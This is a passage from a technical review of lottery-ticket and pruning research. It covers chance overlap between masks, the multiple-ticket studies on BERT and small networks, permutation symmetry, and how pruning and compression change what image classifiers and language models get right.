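Two masks that each keep half of the weights will share many of them even if the masks are unrelated. Suppose a layer has n weights and each mask keeps k. If the masks are independent, each weight in the first has a k/n chance of being in the second, so they share k²/n weights on average. For n = 1,000 and k = 200, that is 40 weights, or 20% of each mask. The exact number x follows the hypergeometric distribution:

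P(x) = C(k, x) · C(n − k, k − x) / C(n, k)

In this example, about 95% of pairs would share between 30 and 50 weights. With a million weights and 200,000 kept, the overlap would be within 0.2 percentage points of 20% for nearly all pairs, so even a weak relationship between two masks would be visible.

Some studies instead use Jaccard similarity, the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. For two independent masks that each keep a fraction p of the weights, it is about p/(2 − p).

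| Weights remaining | Share of each mask found in the other, by chance | Jaccard similarity, by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.05 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.01 |

Very sparse masks therefore look almost completely different even when they are exactly as similar as chance predicts.

The comparison also has to be made within each layer. Suppose a network has two layers of equal size, and two independent masks each keep 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Each mask keeps half of the network, but on average they share 81% of the first layer and 1% of the second, which is 82% of each mask. If they kept half of each layer instead, they would share 50%. The masks agree only on how much of each layer to keep, which was all that mattered in some of Su and colleagues' experiments.

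### Many masks in one trained network

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, looked for good and bad subnetworks in BERT. They fine-tuned it on nine language tasks and pruned it for as long as it kept at least 90% of its original score. In one version they deleted the smallest weights, 10% at a time, and in the other they deleted whole attention heads and MLPs (the small feed-forward networks in each layer). They estimated the importance of each head or MLP as the average of |∂L/∂ξ|, where ξ is a gate that is 1 when the head or MLP is present and 0 when it is absent.

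They called what survived the "good" subnetwork and compared it with two others of the same size. The random subnetwork was drawn from the whole model. The "bad" one consisted of the parts that pruning had removed, plus some chosen at random from the rest. They tested each subnetwork without further training, then reset it to BERT's pretrained weights and fine-tuned it again. They used two tasks: MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. These are the average accuracies over five runs, in %.

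| Subnetwork | MNLI, pruned only | MNLI, retrained | QNLI, pruned only | QNLI, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, whole parts | 76 | 80 | 83 | 89 |
| Random, whole parts | 64 | 79 | 69 | 84 |
| Bad, whole parts | 60 | 80 | 63 | 77 |
| Good, single weights | 78 | 84 | 84 | 91 |
| Random, single weights | 33 | 76 | 51 | 81 |
| Bad, single weights | 32 | 62 | 51 | 61 |

The full model scored 84% and 92%, and always giving the most common answer would score 35% and 51%.

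The paper's title fits only some of these results. When Prasanna and colleagues pruned whole parts and retrained, all three subnetworks did about equally well on MNLI, a few points below the full model. When they pruned individual weights, the random and bad subnetworks did no better than guessing before retraining, and the bad one stayed far behind even afterward. Many different parts of BERT can therefore learn these tasks, but this doesn't mean that many different parts of the fine-tuned model already perform them. The two nearly separate GPT-2 subnetworks that Chen and colleagues found are better evidence for the second claim, because both worked without retraining.

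The good and bad subnetworks also overlap, because most of them kept more than half of the model. If the good subnetwork keeps 60%, pruning has removed only 40%, so a bad subnetwork of the same size must take a third of its parts from the good one. The bad subnetworks' scores also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points on QNLI after retraining whole parts.

A randomly pruned BERT with random weights in place of the pretrained ones reached only 63% on MNLI and 59% on QNLI after training, well below the bad subnetworks made of whole parts. The tasks are therefore too hard for just any network of this size, and pretraining seems to have left useful information throughout the model.

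The good subnetworks also changed from run to run, even though the runs differed only in the random starting weights of a small output layer. Prasanna and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how consistently each head survived, and found values from 0.15 to 0.32. Most heads had similarly low importance scores, so small differences decided which ones survived, just as the slightly larger weights of h₁ decided which unit survived in the two-unit network.

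A part of the model can survive every pruning run without being necessary for learning the task. The parts that survived in every run made up only about 10% to 26% of the model for most tasks, and after retraining they lost about 10 points on average. On six of the nine tasks, random and bad subnetworks of the same size did nearly as well. On MNLI, for example, the surviving parts reached 76%, the random subnetwork 75% and the bad one 77%. The surviving parts did have an advantage on some tasks. On QNLI, they reached 83% and the bad subnetwork only 57%.

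### Many masks from one initialization

Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, repeated IMP five times from each of five sets of initial weights. They used a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They intended the five runs from each set to differ only in SGD noise.

With 50% of weights remaining, pairs of masks mostly shared between 45% and 55% of their weights in each layer, close to the 50% expected by chance. A few pairs reached 65% in the first layer of the FashionMNIST network. Under heavier pruning, the overlap in that network's larger layers centred on 10%, about what would be expected by chance.

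The masks had no common core either. With half of the weights remaining, about 6% (0.5⁴) of the weights in one mask would be in all four of the others by chance, and the measured figure was roughly 7% to 10%. About 3% (0.5⁵) of all weights would be in none of the five masks by chance, and the measured figure was 2% to 3%. Grosse and Backes conclude that an initialization contains a distribution of capable subnetworks rather than a single winner.

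There are two reasons for caution. The small networks were most accurate in the first two pruning rounds, with 50% and 40% of their weights remaining, and lost accuracy after that. At such mild levels of pruning, a random mask might have done as well, as it did for VGG-16 in Frankle and colleagues' experiments. Grosse and Backes also compare the overlap of their masks with the overlap expected by chance, but they don't compare the accuracy of their tickets with that of random masks.

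The other problem is that the original runs may not have started from the same saved weights. When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness in training, the overlaps rose well above chance, to between 30% and 60% in some layers where chance predicted 10%. This fits the idea that SGD noise determines which mask emerges. But the correlation between each ticket's initial and final weights changed too. In the small networks, it was scattered around zero in the original experiments and mostly above 0.6 in the new ones. Sharing randomness across runs shouldn't affect how closely each run's final weights resemble its own starting weights, so the two sets of experiments probably differed in some other way too. If the original runs started from different weights, the chance-level overlap was between masks from different initializations.

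Paganini and Forde (2020), in *On Iterative Neural Network Pruning, Reinitialization, and the Similarity of Masks*, compared pruning methods starting from the same initial weights. They pruned LeNet, a convolutional network with about 60,000 weights, on MNIST. Some methods deleted single weights, others deleted whole channels, and a hybrid deleted channels in the convolutional layers and single weights elsewhere. Each round removed 20% of what remained in each layer and reset the surviving weights to their initial values.

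They report that several of the channel-pruning methods found subnetworks with similar accuracy and "little to no overlap". They measured overlap with Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard similarity), and the distance grew with every round. But some growth would be expected by chance, since two independent masks that each keep 10% of the weights have a distance of about 0.95.

Their accuracy figures also suggest that many different masks work here because almost any choice of channels does. In the fourth round, with about 40% of weights remaining, methods that chose channels by the size of their weights reached 95.4% to 95.8%, and choosing channels at random reached 95.1%.

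Better evidence for multiple tickets would be two masks of the same size that both work, overlap little, and are sparse enough that random masks fail. The masks from the hybrid method and ordinary magnitude pruning come closest to this. In the tenth round, with about a tenth of the weights remaining, they reached 96.9% and 96.5% accuracy, while randomly chosen weights reached 11.3%. But both methods use the same rule in the fully connected layers, which hold nearly all of LeNet's weights, so they may have found largely the same subnetwork.

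Paganini and Forde also compared resetting the surviving weights to their initial values with continuing from their trained values. The two procedures gave similar accuracy on this simple task but significantly different masks, even with the same pruning rule and initial weights. A mask therefore depends partly on the procedure, and finding the same mask repeatedly may only mean that the procedure is consistent.

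The masks still had some structure in common. When magnitude pruning deleted single weights from the second convolutional layer, it removed nearly every weight connected to certain input channels, which made its masks more like those from channel pruning than like random ones. The inputs that the two kinds of method removed seem to partly overlap, even though one scored each weight separately and the other scored whole channels. The pattern disappeared when the surviving weights kept their trained values between rounds.

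### Many masks in one untrained network

The multi-prize lottery ticket hypothesis sounds like a claim about the number of tickets, but its "prizes" are three properties of a single ticket. The ticket is about as accurate as a trained dense network, it needs no weight training, and it still works when its weights, and sometimes its units' outputs, can take only two values. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura state that a large enough random network contains several such tickets. Their theorem guarantees one for each target network. If the target has ℓ layers of n units, the random network needs 2ℓ layers with a width of order

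ℓn^(3/2)/ε + ℓn log(ℓn/δ)

where ε is the error and δ the probability of failure. The width grows with 1/ε instead of log(1/ε) because sums of equal-sized weights can take only evenly spaced values. Halving the gap between those values takes about twice as many weights.

Diffenderfer and Kailkhura kept 20% of the weights in a random ResNet-18, restricted them to two values, and reached 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.0% for the trained dense network. In other networks, masks of quite different sizes were about equally accurate. A smaller mask could lie entirely inside a larger one, so both might rely on the same minimal subnetwork. Diffenderfer and Kailkhura didn't measure how much the masks overlap, so the number of separate tickets remains unknown.

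Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Supermasks in Superposition*, found thousands of masks in one random network by freezing its weights and learning a separate mask for each task. Learning a new task couldn't reduce performance on earlier ones because the weights never changed.

If the network isn't told which task an image comes from, it can work this out by mixing all k masks:

p(α) = f(x; W ⊙ Σ αᵢMⁱ), with every αᵢ starting at 1/k

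The right mask should produce a confident output, so the method measures the uncertainty of the mixed output and picks the mask for which increasing the share αᵢ would reduce that uncertainty fastest. This takes a single gradient calculation.

Wortsman and colleagues created 2,500 tasks from MNIST, each with its own fixed shuffle of the pixels. A single random Lenet-300-100 with 2,500 masks reached an average accuracy of 93.5%, with the mask for each image selected from that image alone. Separately trained networks reached 94.7%.

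Each shuffled task is statistically the same problem as the original. Shuffling the pixels has the same effect as shuffling the random weights attached to them, and those weights are independent draws from one distribution. The experiment therefore shows 2,500 times that a random network of this size contains a good mask for MNIST. It doesn't show that the network contains 2,500 ways of doing one task, because a mask fitted to one shuffle wouldn't be expected to work on another.

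A harder test divided ImageNet into 100 tasks of ten classes each. When the task was specified, a single ResNet-50 with random weights averaged 89.6% accuracy using a different mask for each task, compared with 92.6% for separately trained networks. The masks took up about 195 megabytes, compared with about 10,200 for the separate networks. A random network can therefore contain good solutions to many quite different tasks, but these solutions are not interchangeable, because each mask is for its own task.

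### Different masks, same mechanism?

Comparing masks weight by weight ignores permutation symmetry, the fact that we can renumber hidden units without changing what a network computes. Suppose a network with one hidden layer outputs W₂ReLU(W₁x), and let Π be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so

(W₂Πᵀ) ReLU(ΠW₁x) = W₂ReLU(W₁x)

Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, puts the same weights in different places without changing the network's output. A layer with d units has d! orderings, so Lenet-300-100, with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, has 300! × 100! equivalent versions, or about 10⁷⁷².

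Two masks that differ only in how the hidden units are numbered can appear to have nothing in common. Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and two hidden units. In one network, unit 1 keeps only its connection to a and unit 2 keeps only its connection to b. In another, unit 1 keeps b and unit 2 keeps a. The masks have no kept weights in common, although two random masks of this size would share one of their two on average. If we swap the units in the second network, the masks are identical.

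Chance-level overlap between different initializations is therefore weak evidence that the networks work differently. Grosse and Backes concluded that none of their tickets was a relabelled version of another, because no two gave identical outputs. This test excludes only exact relabelled copies. Two networks could use the same mechanism with its units in a different order and still have slightly different weights, which would make their outputs slightly different too.

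Adnan and colleagues tested relabelling more directly when they rearranged one dense network's mask to fit another. For layer l, the rearranged mask is

π_l m_l (π_(l−1))ᵀ

where m_l is the original mask and π_l reorders the layer's units. The second reordering is needed because the layer's inputs come from units that have also moved.

The gains in small residual networks also appeared in harder tasks. In a ResNet-20 four times the usual width, trained on CIFAR-100 with 10% of weights remaining, the original ticket reached 75.4% accuracy. With new starting weights, the rearranged mask reached 72.5% and the unaltered mask 71.1%, so rearranging closed about a third of the gap. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the rearranged mask improved accuracy by nearly two points at higher sparsities, but a large gap remained. On VGG-11, it came close to the original ticket when the weights were rewound to a late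 enough point in training.

The remaining gap has two possible explanations. One is that the method, which matches units one layer at a time, doesn't always find the best ordering. On ImageNet, Adnan and colleagues used only a small part of the training data for matching, and an error barrier remained between the dense networks afterward. The better results in wider networks, where matching is more accurate, support this explanation. The other is that two networks may have learned partly different mechanisms, which no reordering could align, and independently pruned networks do disagree on many images.

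Adnan and colleagues cite a result by Sharma and colleagues (2024) that favours a common structure. A reordering of units that aligned two dense networks also aligned the sparse networks obtained by pruning them separately. In some networks, a mask could be reused after reordering with no loss of accuracy. A more direct test would be to prune both dense networks, align their units and count how many weights the two masks share. Overlap well above chance would show that the pruning runs had found related subnetworks.

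Permutation symmetry also affects how we count mechanisms within a single network. In the two-unit network, the mask that keeps h₁ and the mask that keeps h₂ share no weights, but swapping the units turns one into the other, so they are two copies of the same computation. They count as two interchangeable mechanisms but only one method.

### Evidence for shared structure

If one mask works for many tasks, it may contain something that all of them require. Prasanna and colleagues cite Morcos and colleagues (2019) as showing that winning tickets generalize across image datasets. A survey by Liu and colleagues describes similar findings for models that combine images and text, where subnetworks found for one task transfer reasonably well to others.

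*The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) compared masks found for individual tasks with a mask found on masked language modelling, the task of filling in missing words on which BERT was originally trained. These are some of its results:

| Task | Weights remaining | Full BERT | Task's own mask | Language-modelling mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 30% | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.6 |
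| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 30% | 89.1 | 88.9 | 89.4 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 60% | 88.1 | 87.7 | 87.8 |
| QQP (recognizing paraphrased questions) | 10% | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.5 |
| CoLA (judging grammaticality) | 50% | 54.5 | 53.8 | 51.6 |

The paper counts the language-modelling mask as a winning ticket on five of ten tasks, each tested at the sparsest level where the task's own mask was still a winning ticket. This shows that one mask can be widely useful, but it doesn't rule out other good masks. The scores don show how much the language-modelling mask overlaps with a task's own mask. On MNLI, for example, the two may have little in common, which would mean the task has at least two good masks of the same size, or they may overlap heavily and perhaps contain the same core.

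Even when subnetworks overlap more than chance would predict, the cause may not be a shared mechanism. In Prasanna and colleagues' experiments, the good subnetworks for different tasks shared more heads than independent choices would, but the overlap didn't follow the similarity of the tasks. The subnetworks for two paraphrasing tasks overlapped less with each other than one of them did with the subnetwork for MNLI. Grosse and Backes found above-chance overlap even between masks for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 when the runs shared initial weights and some of their randomness. This may be because weights that start out large often stay large, so magnitude pruning keeps them whatever the task. Pretrained weights could have the same effect in BERT.

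Wortsman and colleagues avoided this problem by learning their masks on random weights that were all the same size within a layer. One experiment divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes each. Starting the search for each new mask from the average of the earlier ones raised accuracy from 89.6% to 91.7%, which matched separately trained networks. The earlier masks must have contained something useful for the later tasks that can't have come from differences in the sizes of the initial weights.

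Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, also seems to concentrate its changes in part of a language model. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it leaves many weights unchanged even when it could update all of them. The unchanged weights still take part in every calculation, and the updated ones might do nothing useful without them, so the updated weights are not a subnetwork in the sense of a mask. The result shows which weights training changed, but a small change can redirect a mechanism spread across the whole model.

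A simpler model can show which units have learned something. In the 2024/2025 doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics*, Thériault studied restricted Boltzmann machines, networks whose hidden units learn patterns in data so that the network can generate similar data. A teacher network generated the data, and a student network learned from it. When the student had more hidden units than it needed, only some of them came to resemble the teacher's. Thériault proposes this as a toy model of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

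The useful units in such a student match the teacher's units, but the data don't determine which of the student's units will do so. Suppose a teacher has three hidden units, and exactly three of a student's ten units come to match them. Those three can be chosen in 120 ways. If two students trained from different random weights each settle on one of these choices at random, they will have on average only 0.9 useful units in the same positions, even though both have learned the same three patterns.

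## Does a pruned subnetwork behave like the full network?

Most of the subnetworks described so far were judged by their average accuracy. Matching the dense network's accuracy doesn't show that the deleted weights had no effect, because two networks can get the same number of inputs right without getting the same ones right. If both are 76% accurate, each is wrong on 24% of inputs, so they could disagree on up to 48%.

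Compressing a language model can change its answers even when its benchmark accuracy stays about the same. Compression includes pruning and quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compression turned right answers wrong and wrong answers right in similar proportions, so average accuracy hardly changed. They call these changes flips. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form answers, even when their benchmark accuracy was similar.

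### Which images change?

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such changes in image classifiers. They trained 30 dense ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and 30 more at each of four pruning levels, all from separate random starting weights. They pruned gradually during training, removing the smallest weights. Comparing groups of 30 averages out some of the differences caused by random starting weights and SGD noise.

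They tested whether each class's accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also found the label that each group of 30 networks most often gave each image, and counted the images for which the dense and pruned groups' most common labels differed.

| Weights remaining | Accuracy | Classes significantly affected (of 1,000) | Images with a changed label (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
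| 100% | 76.7% | – | – |
| 70% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 30% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 10% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

With 10% of weights remaining, accuracy fell by only four points, but the most common predicted label changed on one image in ten. Among the affected classes, losses in accuracy were also more concentrated than gains, with the average fall much larger than the average rise.

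The figures for light pruning are weaker evidence. At the 5% significance threshold, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance, and only 68 did. Some images would also change label between any two groups of networks. If 16 of 30 networks label an image a canoe and 14 label it a paddle, the majority could easily be reversed in another 30. Storing the weights in 16 bits instead of 32 left accuracy almost unchanged but changed the labels of 2,019 images, more than the lightest pruning did.

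The affected images are hard to classify. Dense networks got 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. In a study with 85 participants, 59% of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. Fine distinctions, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, were required for 44% of the affected images and 9% of the others. About 20% of the affected images had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Pruned networks were also less accurate than dense networks on damaged images. With 10% of weights remaining, their accuracy was 40% lower on images with one type of random noise and 8% lower on images with altered brightness.

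Hooker and colleagues suggest that large networks use much of their extra capacity for unusual examples. If so, the deleted weights can seem unnecessary because they matter for only a few test images. But the researchers trained the pruned networks separately, so the experiment shows what sparse networks fail to learn, not what particular weights did in a dense network.

### Do the units keep their roles?

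Deleting individual weights leaves every unit in place, so we can check whether the units still respond to the same things. Frankle and Bau (2019) did this for ResNet-50 in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They used network dissection, which compares the parts of an image where a unit responds most strongly with the parts that people have labelled as a particular object, texture or scene. A unit counts as interpretable if the overlap is more than 5% of the two areas combined.

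Frankle and Bau pruned the network using IMP with rewinding and examined 2,048 units in its last group of layers. The number of interpretable units stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights remained, then fell along with accuracy. Pruning didn't make the network more interpretable, as it might have if the extra weights had only been obscuring a simpler mechanism.

Individual units changed more than one would expect from the total. With about 11% of weights remaining, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those detected the same concept as before, so only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their role. Even these units had to relearn their roles because of the rewinding. Frankle and Bau don't report how many units would change roles if the dense network were retrained from the same point, so SGD noise may explain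 some of the changes.

### A small part that takes over

In some small networks, most of the units end up idle. In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on lists of 40 numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of the numbers in three fixed positions, and the network has to learn which positions those are from 1,000 examples. If they hold +1, −1 and −1, for example, the answer is +1.

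The networks first learned all the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. Much later, accuracy on new examples suddenly rose to 100%, a pattern known as grokking. To find the units responsible, Merrill and colleagues deleted units in order, starting with those with the smallest incoming weights, for as long as every prediction stayed the same. A large part of the network remained when they did this before the jump in accuracy. After the jump, only six units remained in three of the five runs and eight in the other two.

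These few units reproduced the full network's predictions by themselves, while the remaining units became worse at doing so after the jump. The small subnetwork is therefore sufficient, and apparently necessary, for those predictions. Merrill and colleagues describe the change as a competition in which a sparse subnetwork replaces a dense one. The weights of the sparse subnetwork's units grew rapidly, while weight decay shrank those of most other units towards zero.

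Until shortly before the jump, the winning units' weights were about the same size on average as those of the other units. Each network may have had one essential mechanism, but the task didn't determine which one, because several solutions were possible. Eight units are enough to give each combination of the three numbers its own detector, and Merrill and colleagues constructed another solution with six. A solution with four units also exists, but none of the runs produced it.

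### A shared core in BERT

Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested whether this kind of competition also occurs in BERT. They fine-tuned it on MNLI and, like Juneja and colleagues, tested it on trick sentence pairs that a word-matching shortcut gets wrong. Accuracy on ordinary pairs levelled off early, but accuracy on the trick pairs rose much later, as in grokking. If competition were the cause, BERT should contain separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the better solution, and the smallest subnetwork able to match the full model should shrink as the better solution takes over.

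Bhaskar and colleagues froze the fine-tuned model and learned masks over its attention heads and MLPs, training each mask to reproduce the full model's predictions. They replaced each deleted part with its average output and ran the search with 12 random seeds at each size. They didn't retrain the subnetworks, so the results reflect what the trained model already contained.

With half of these parts kept, all 12 subnetworks came within about three percentage points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary sentences, but they differed widely on the trick pairs. One kind of pair tests whether the model wrongly treats "If the artist slept, the actor ran" as implying "The actor ran". Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%, compared with 33.0% for the full model. The subnetwork with the highest score got only 19.5% on pairs in which the subject and object swap places. Another scored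 18.0% on the first kind of pair and 41.4% on the second. With 30% of the parts kept, accuracy on ordinary sentences was still 74% to 76%, but almost every subnetwork failed almost every kind of trick pair.

Despite these differences, nine of BERT's 144 attention heads appeared in every subnetwork of both sizes. If 12 masks each kept a random 30% of the heads, they would share an average of 144 × 0.3¹², or about 0.00008, heads. The same nine heads also appeared in subnetworks from earlier in fine-tuning, before the model could handle the trick pairs. As the model learned to handle them, the smallest subnetwork that matched its performance on those pairs grew instead of shrinking. Both results are evidence against separate competing subnetworks.

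Four of the nine heads connect words that appear in both sentences, which is what the word-matching shortcut needs. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore call the nine heads the heuristic core. We might expect the model to handle trick pairs better without them, but removing some of them had the opposite effect (accuracy in %):

| Heads removed from the full model | Ordinary sentences | Subject and object swapped | "If" sentences |
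|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 33.5 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 28.5 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 28.2 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 21.2 |
| All three of these | 80.4 | 3.6 | 20.1 |

Other heads seem to build on the core's output. For instance, the model presumably has to match the repeated words before it can detect that the subject and object have swapped places. Not all nine heads work this way. Removing one of the later ones, in layer 10, raised accuracy on the "if" sentences to 41.1%.

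In BERT, parts of the core are necessary for handling the trick pairs, but the core isn't sufficient, because the sparsest subnetworks contain it and still fail. Different selections of the additional heads do equally well on ordinary sentences, but each preserves different abilities on the trick pairs. The core isn't clearly essential for ordinary sentences, since removing the three core heads that matter most for the trick pairs lowered the score on ordinary sentences by only 2.9 points.

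All of the masks came from one search method, which might be biased towards certain heads. The removal experiments are better evidence because they don't depend on which heads the search tends to select. Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in two other language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, but warn that much larger models may behave differently.

### Do language models lose facts or reasoning first?

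Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often prune it in one step without retraining. Two standard methods, Wanda and SparseGPT, first run the model on sample text. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input, then deletes the weights with the smallest products. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deletions.

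In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) used SparseGPT to test how far they could prune models with 13 to 33 billion weights before accuracy fell by 5% of its original value. The models had to keep 70% of their weights to answer trivia questions from memory, 50% when a passage containing the answer came with the question, and 30% when they had to follow a passage that contradicted what they had learned. *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that factual recall disappears more abruptly than reasoning.

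Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, pruned a model with 70 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are its scores from a single run at each level (in %):

| Weights remaining | Multi-step questions from memory | Competition mathematics | Logic | Reasoning about time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.0 | 63.3 | 78.8 | 100.0 |
| 70% | 14.0 | 63.3 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
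| 60% | 6.0 | 56.7 | 73.9 | 98.8 |
| 50% | 6.0 | 26.7 | 70.9 | 97.2 |
| 40% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 95.6 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.8 | 15.6 |

Performance broke down first on questions that relied on memory. Difficulty also mattered, since performance broke down on competition mathematics well before it did on the easier reasoning tasks. The evidence that facts are lost early comes from only one model, because a second model scored just 1% on the memory questions before pruning, too low to show a meaningful drop.

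Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Llama-3.1-8B. The pruned model kept 84% of the full model's scores on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 76.8% to 19.5%.

Differences between the tests explain part of this disagreement. The knowledge tests were multiple choice, so even a model that knew nothing would get some answers right. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, correct for this with

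c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ)

where a₀ is accuracy before compression, a is accuracy afterward and κ is the accuracy expected from guessing. On MMLU, a knowledge test with four options per question, Llama fell from 61.4% to 40.6%. It seems to have kept 66% of its score, but only 43% after the correction, which is closer to the 25% it kept on GSM8K. For Qwen-2.5-7B, also pruned with Wanda to 50%, the corrected figure for MMLU is 90%, compared with 87% for GSM8K, so the gap almost disappears. Wang and Bagci recalculated 13 published rankings of which abilities are most fragile. Nine of the differences shrank, vanished or reversed once they corrected for guessing or compared tasks in the same format.

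They also ran their own experiments on eight language models, using random damage, pruning and quantization. On 16 short-answer tasks, the corrected score roughly followed

c ≈ e^(−nh)

where h is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of the task in a given answer format. At h = 0.7, a task with n = 1 keeps about 50% of its score and one with n = 2 keeps about 25%. Different kinds of random damage made tasks fail in nearly the same order (a median correlation of 0.90), and pruning and quantization mostly followed that order within each model.

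In these experiments, recall of facts with rare answers failed early, while recall of well-known countries' capitals was among the last abilities to fail. This seems to conflict with *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026), which found that models lost a larger share of their original accuracy on well-known facts than on obscure ones. Wang and Bagci point out that Wu and colleagues grouped facts by how well known the subject of the question was, not the answer, and included facts the model hadn't known before compression.

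Different kinds of reasoning can also respond differently to changes in a model's weights. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited models' weights to suppress memorized text. This harmed factual recall and arithmetic but spared logical reasoning and answering from a supplied passage. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) describes a model that lost some of its layers, trained on nearly 100 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words), and still had trouble with simple arithmetic.

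The order in which Wang and Bagci found that abilities fail did not hold reliably for long answers, and pruning made multi-step reasoning more fragile. So it is still unclear whether recall of facts or long chains of reasoning generally fails first.

### Lost answers and demoted answers

A pruned model can also fail to produce an answer that it can still pick from a list of options. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned Qwen3-8B to 50% of its weights and tested it on questions in nine languages. They kept only the questions that the original model could answer both with and without a list of options. After pruning, the model could still pick the right option but could no longer produce the answer without the list for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

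The first token of these missing answers typically ranked third or fourth among the model's possible next tokens. Always choosing the top token gave 37.8% accuracy, down from 46.9% before pruning. But the right answer appeared in ten random attempts on 56.3% of questions, almost the same as the 57.0% before pruning. This doesn't show that the model could select the right attempt. When the top-token answer was wrong, ten attempts included the right one for 59% of Swahili questions but only 12% of Bengali ones, so some answers may have been lost rather than just ranked lower.

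Pruning can also make a model worse at finishing its reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can be Accurately Pruned Via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction* (Lucas, Behdin and colleagues, 2025) found that some pruned models wrote longer reasoning and still did worse. The sample text used for pruning was part of the cause, and including the model's own reasoning in it reduced the drop in performance. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes pruned models that reach the right answer but then repeat themselves without committing to it, so their low scores overstate how much reasoning ability they have lost.

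In Wang and Bagci's results, the facts that survived random damage also tended to survive Wanda pruning (correlation 0.69), even though Wanda doesn't remove weights at random. We would expect this if each fact depends on many weights and some facts can tolerate more damage than others. But Wang and Bagci didn't examine where the facts were stored, so the correlation doesn't rule out that each fact depends on a small set of essential weights.

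*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) tests more directly whether prunable parts of a network are idle, by removing attention heads that seemed redundant on a language benchmark. The models did about as well on that benchmark as before, and sometimes better, but they reproduced far less of their training text word for word. The heads that seemed redundant differed between two benchmarks, and removing either set reduced this recall. Heads that are redundant for one task can therefore still contribute to another. Removing random heads sometimes reduced recall even more, although it also badly damaged the model's general language ability. Word-for-word recall may therefore depend on heads throughout the model, rather than specifically on the ones that seemed redundant.

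## Can a learned mask show how a trained network computes?

Bhaskar and colleagues found BERT's heuristic core by freezing the fine-tuned model and learning masks over its parts. Many researchers use this method to look for the parts of a trained network that produce an ability. They choose one behaviour, search for a mask that deletes as much of the frozen network as possible while preserving that behaviour, and study what is left.

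Much the same search that finds a mask in a trained network can also turn random weights into a working classifier. Kingetsu, Kobayashi and Suzuki (2021), in *Neural Network Module Decomposition and Recomposition*, used edge-popup, a method for finding supermasks in random networks, on trained image classifiers to cut out subnetworks that each recognize a single class. If a mask can build a solution from random weights, it may also build a new one from trained weights, and we would then learn little about how the network worked before we masked it.

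### Probing BERT with a mask

Researchers use probes to test whether a model's internal activity contains certain information, such as each word's part of speech. A probe is usually a small classifier trained on that activity. If the classifier does well, the model may already have held the information, or the classifier may have learned the task by itself.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used a mask instead. They froze BERT's weights and learned which neurons to delete, along with a simple output layer. Their three tasks were tagging parts of speech, parsing (working out which word depends on which) and finding names of people, places and organizations. As a control, they repeated each search on two random versions of BERT. One kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual words, and the other had no trained weights at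 all (scores in %):

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Classifier | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
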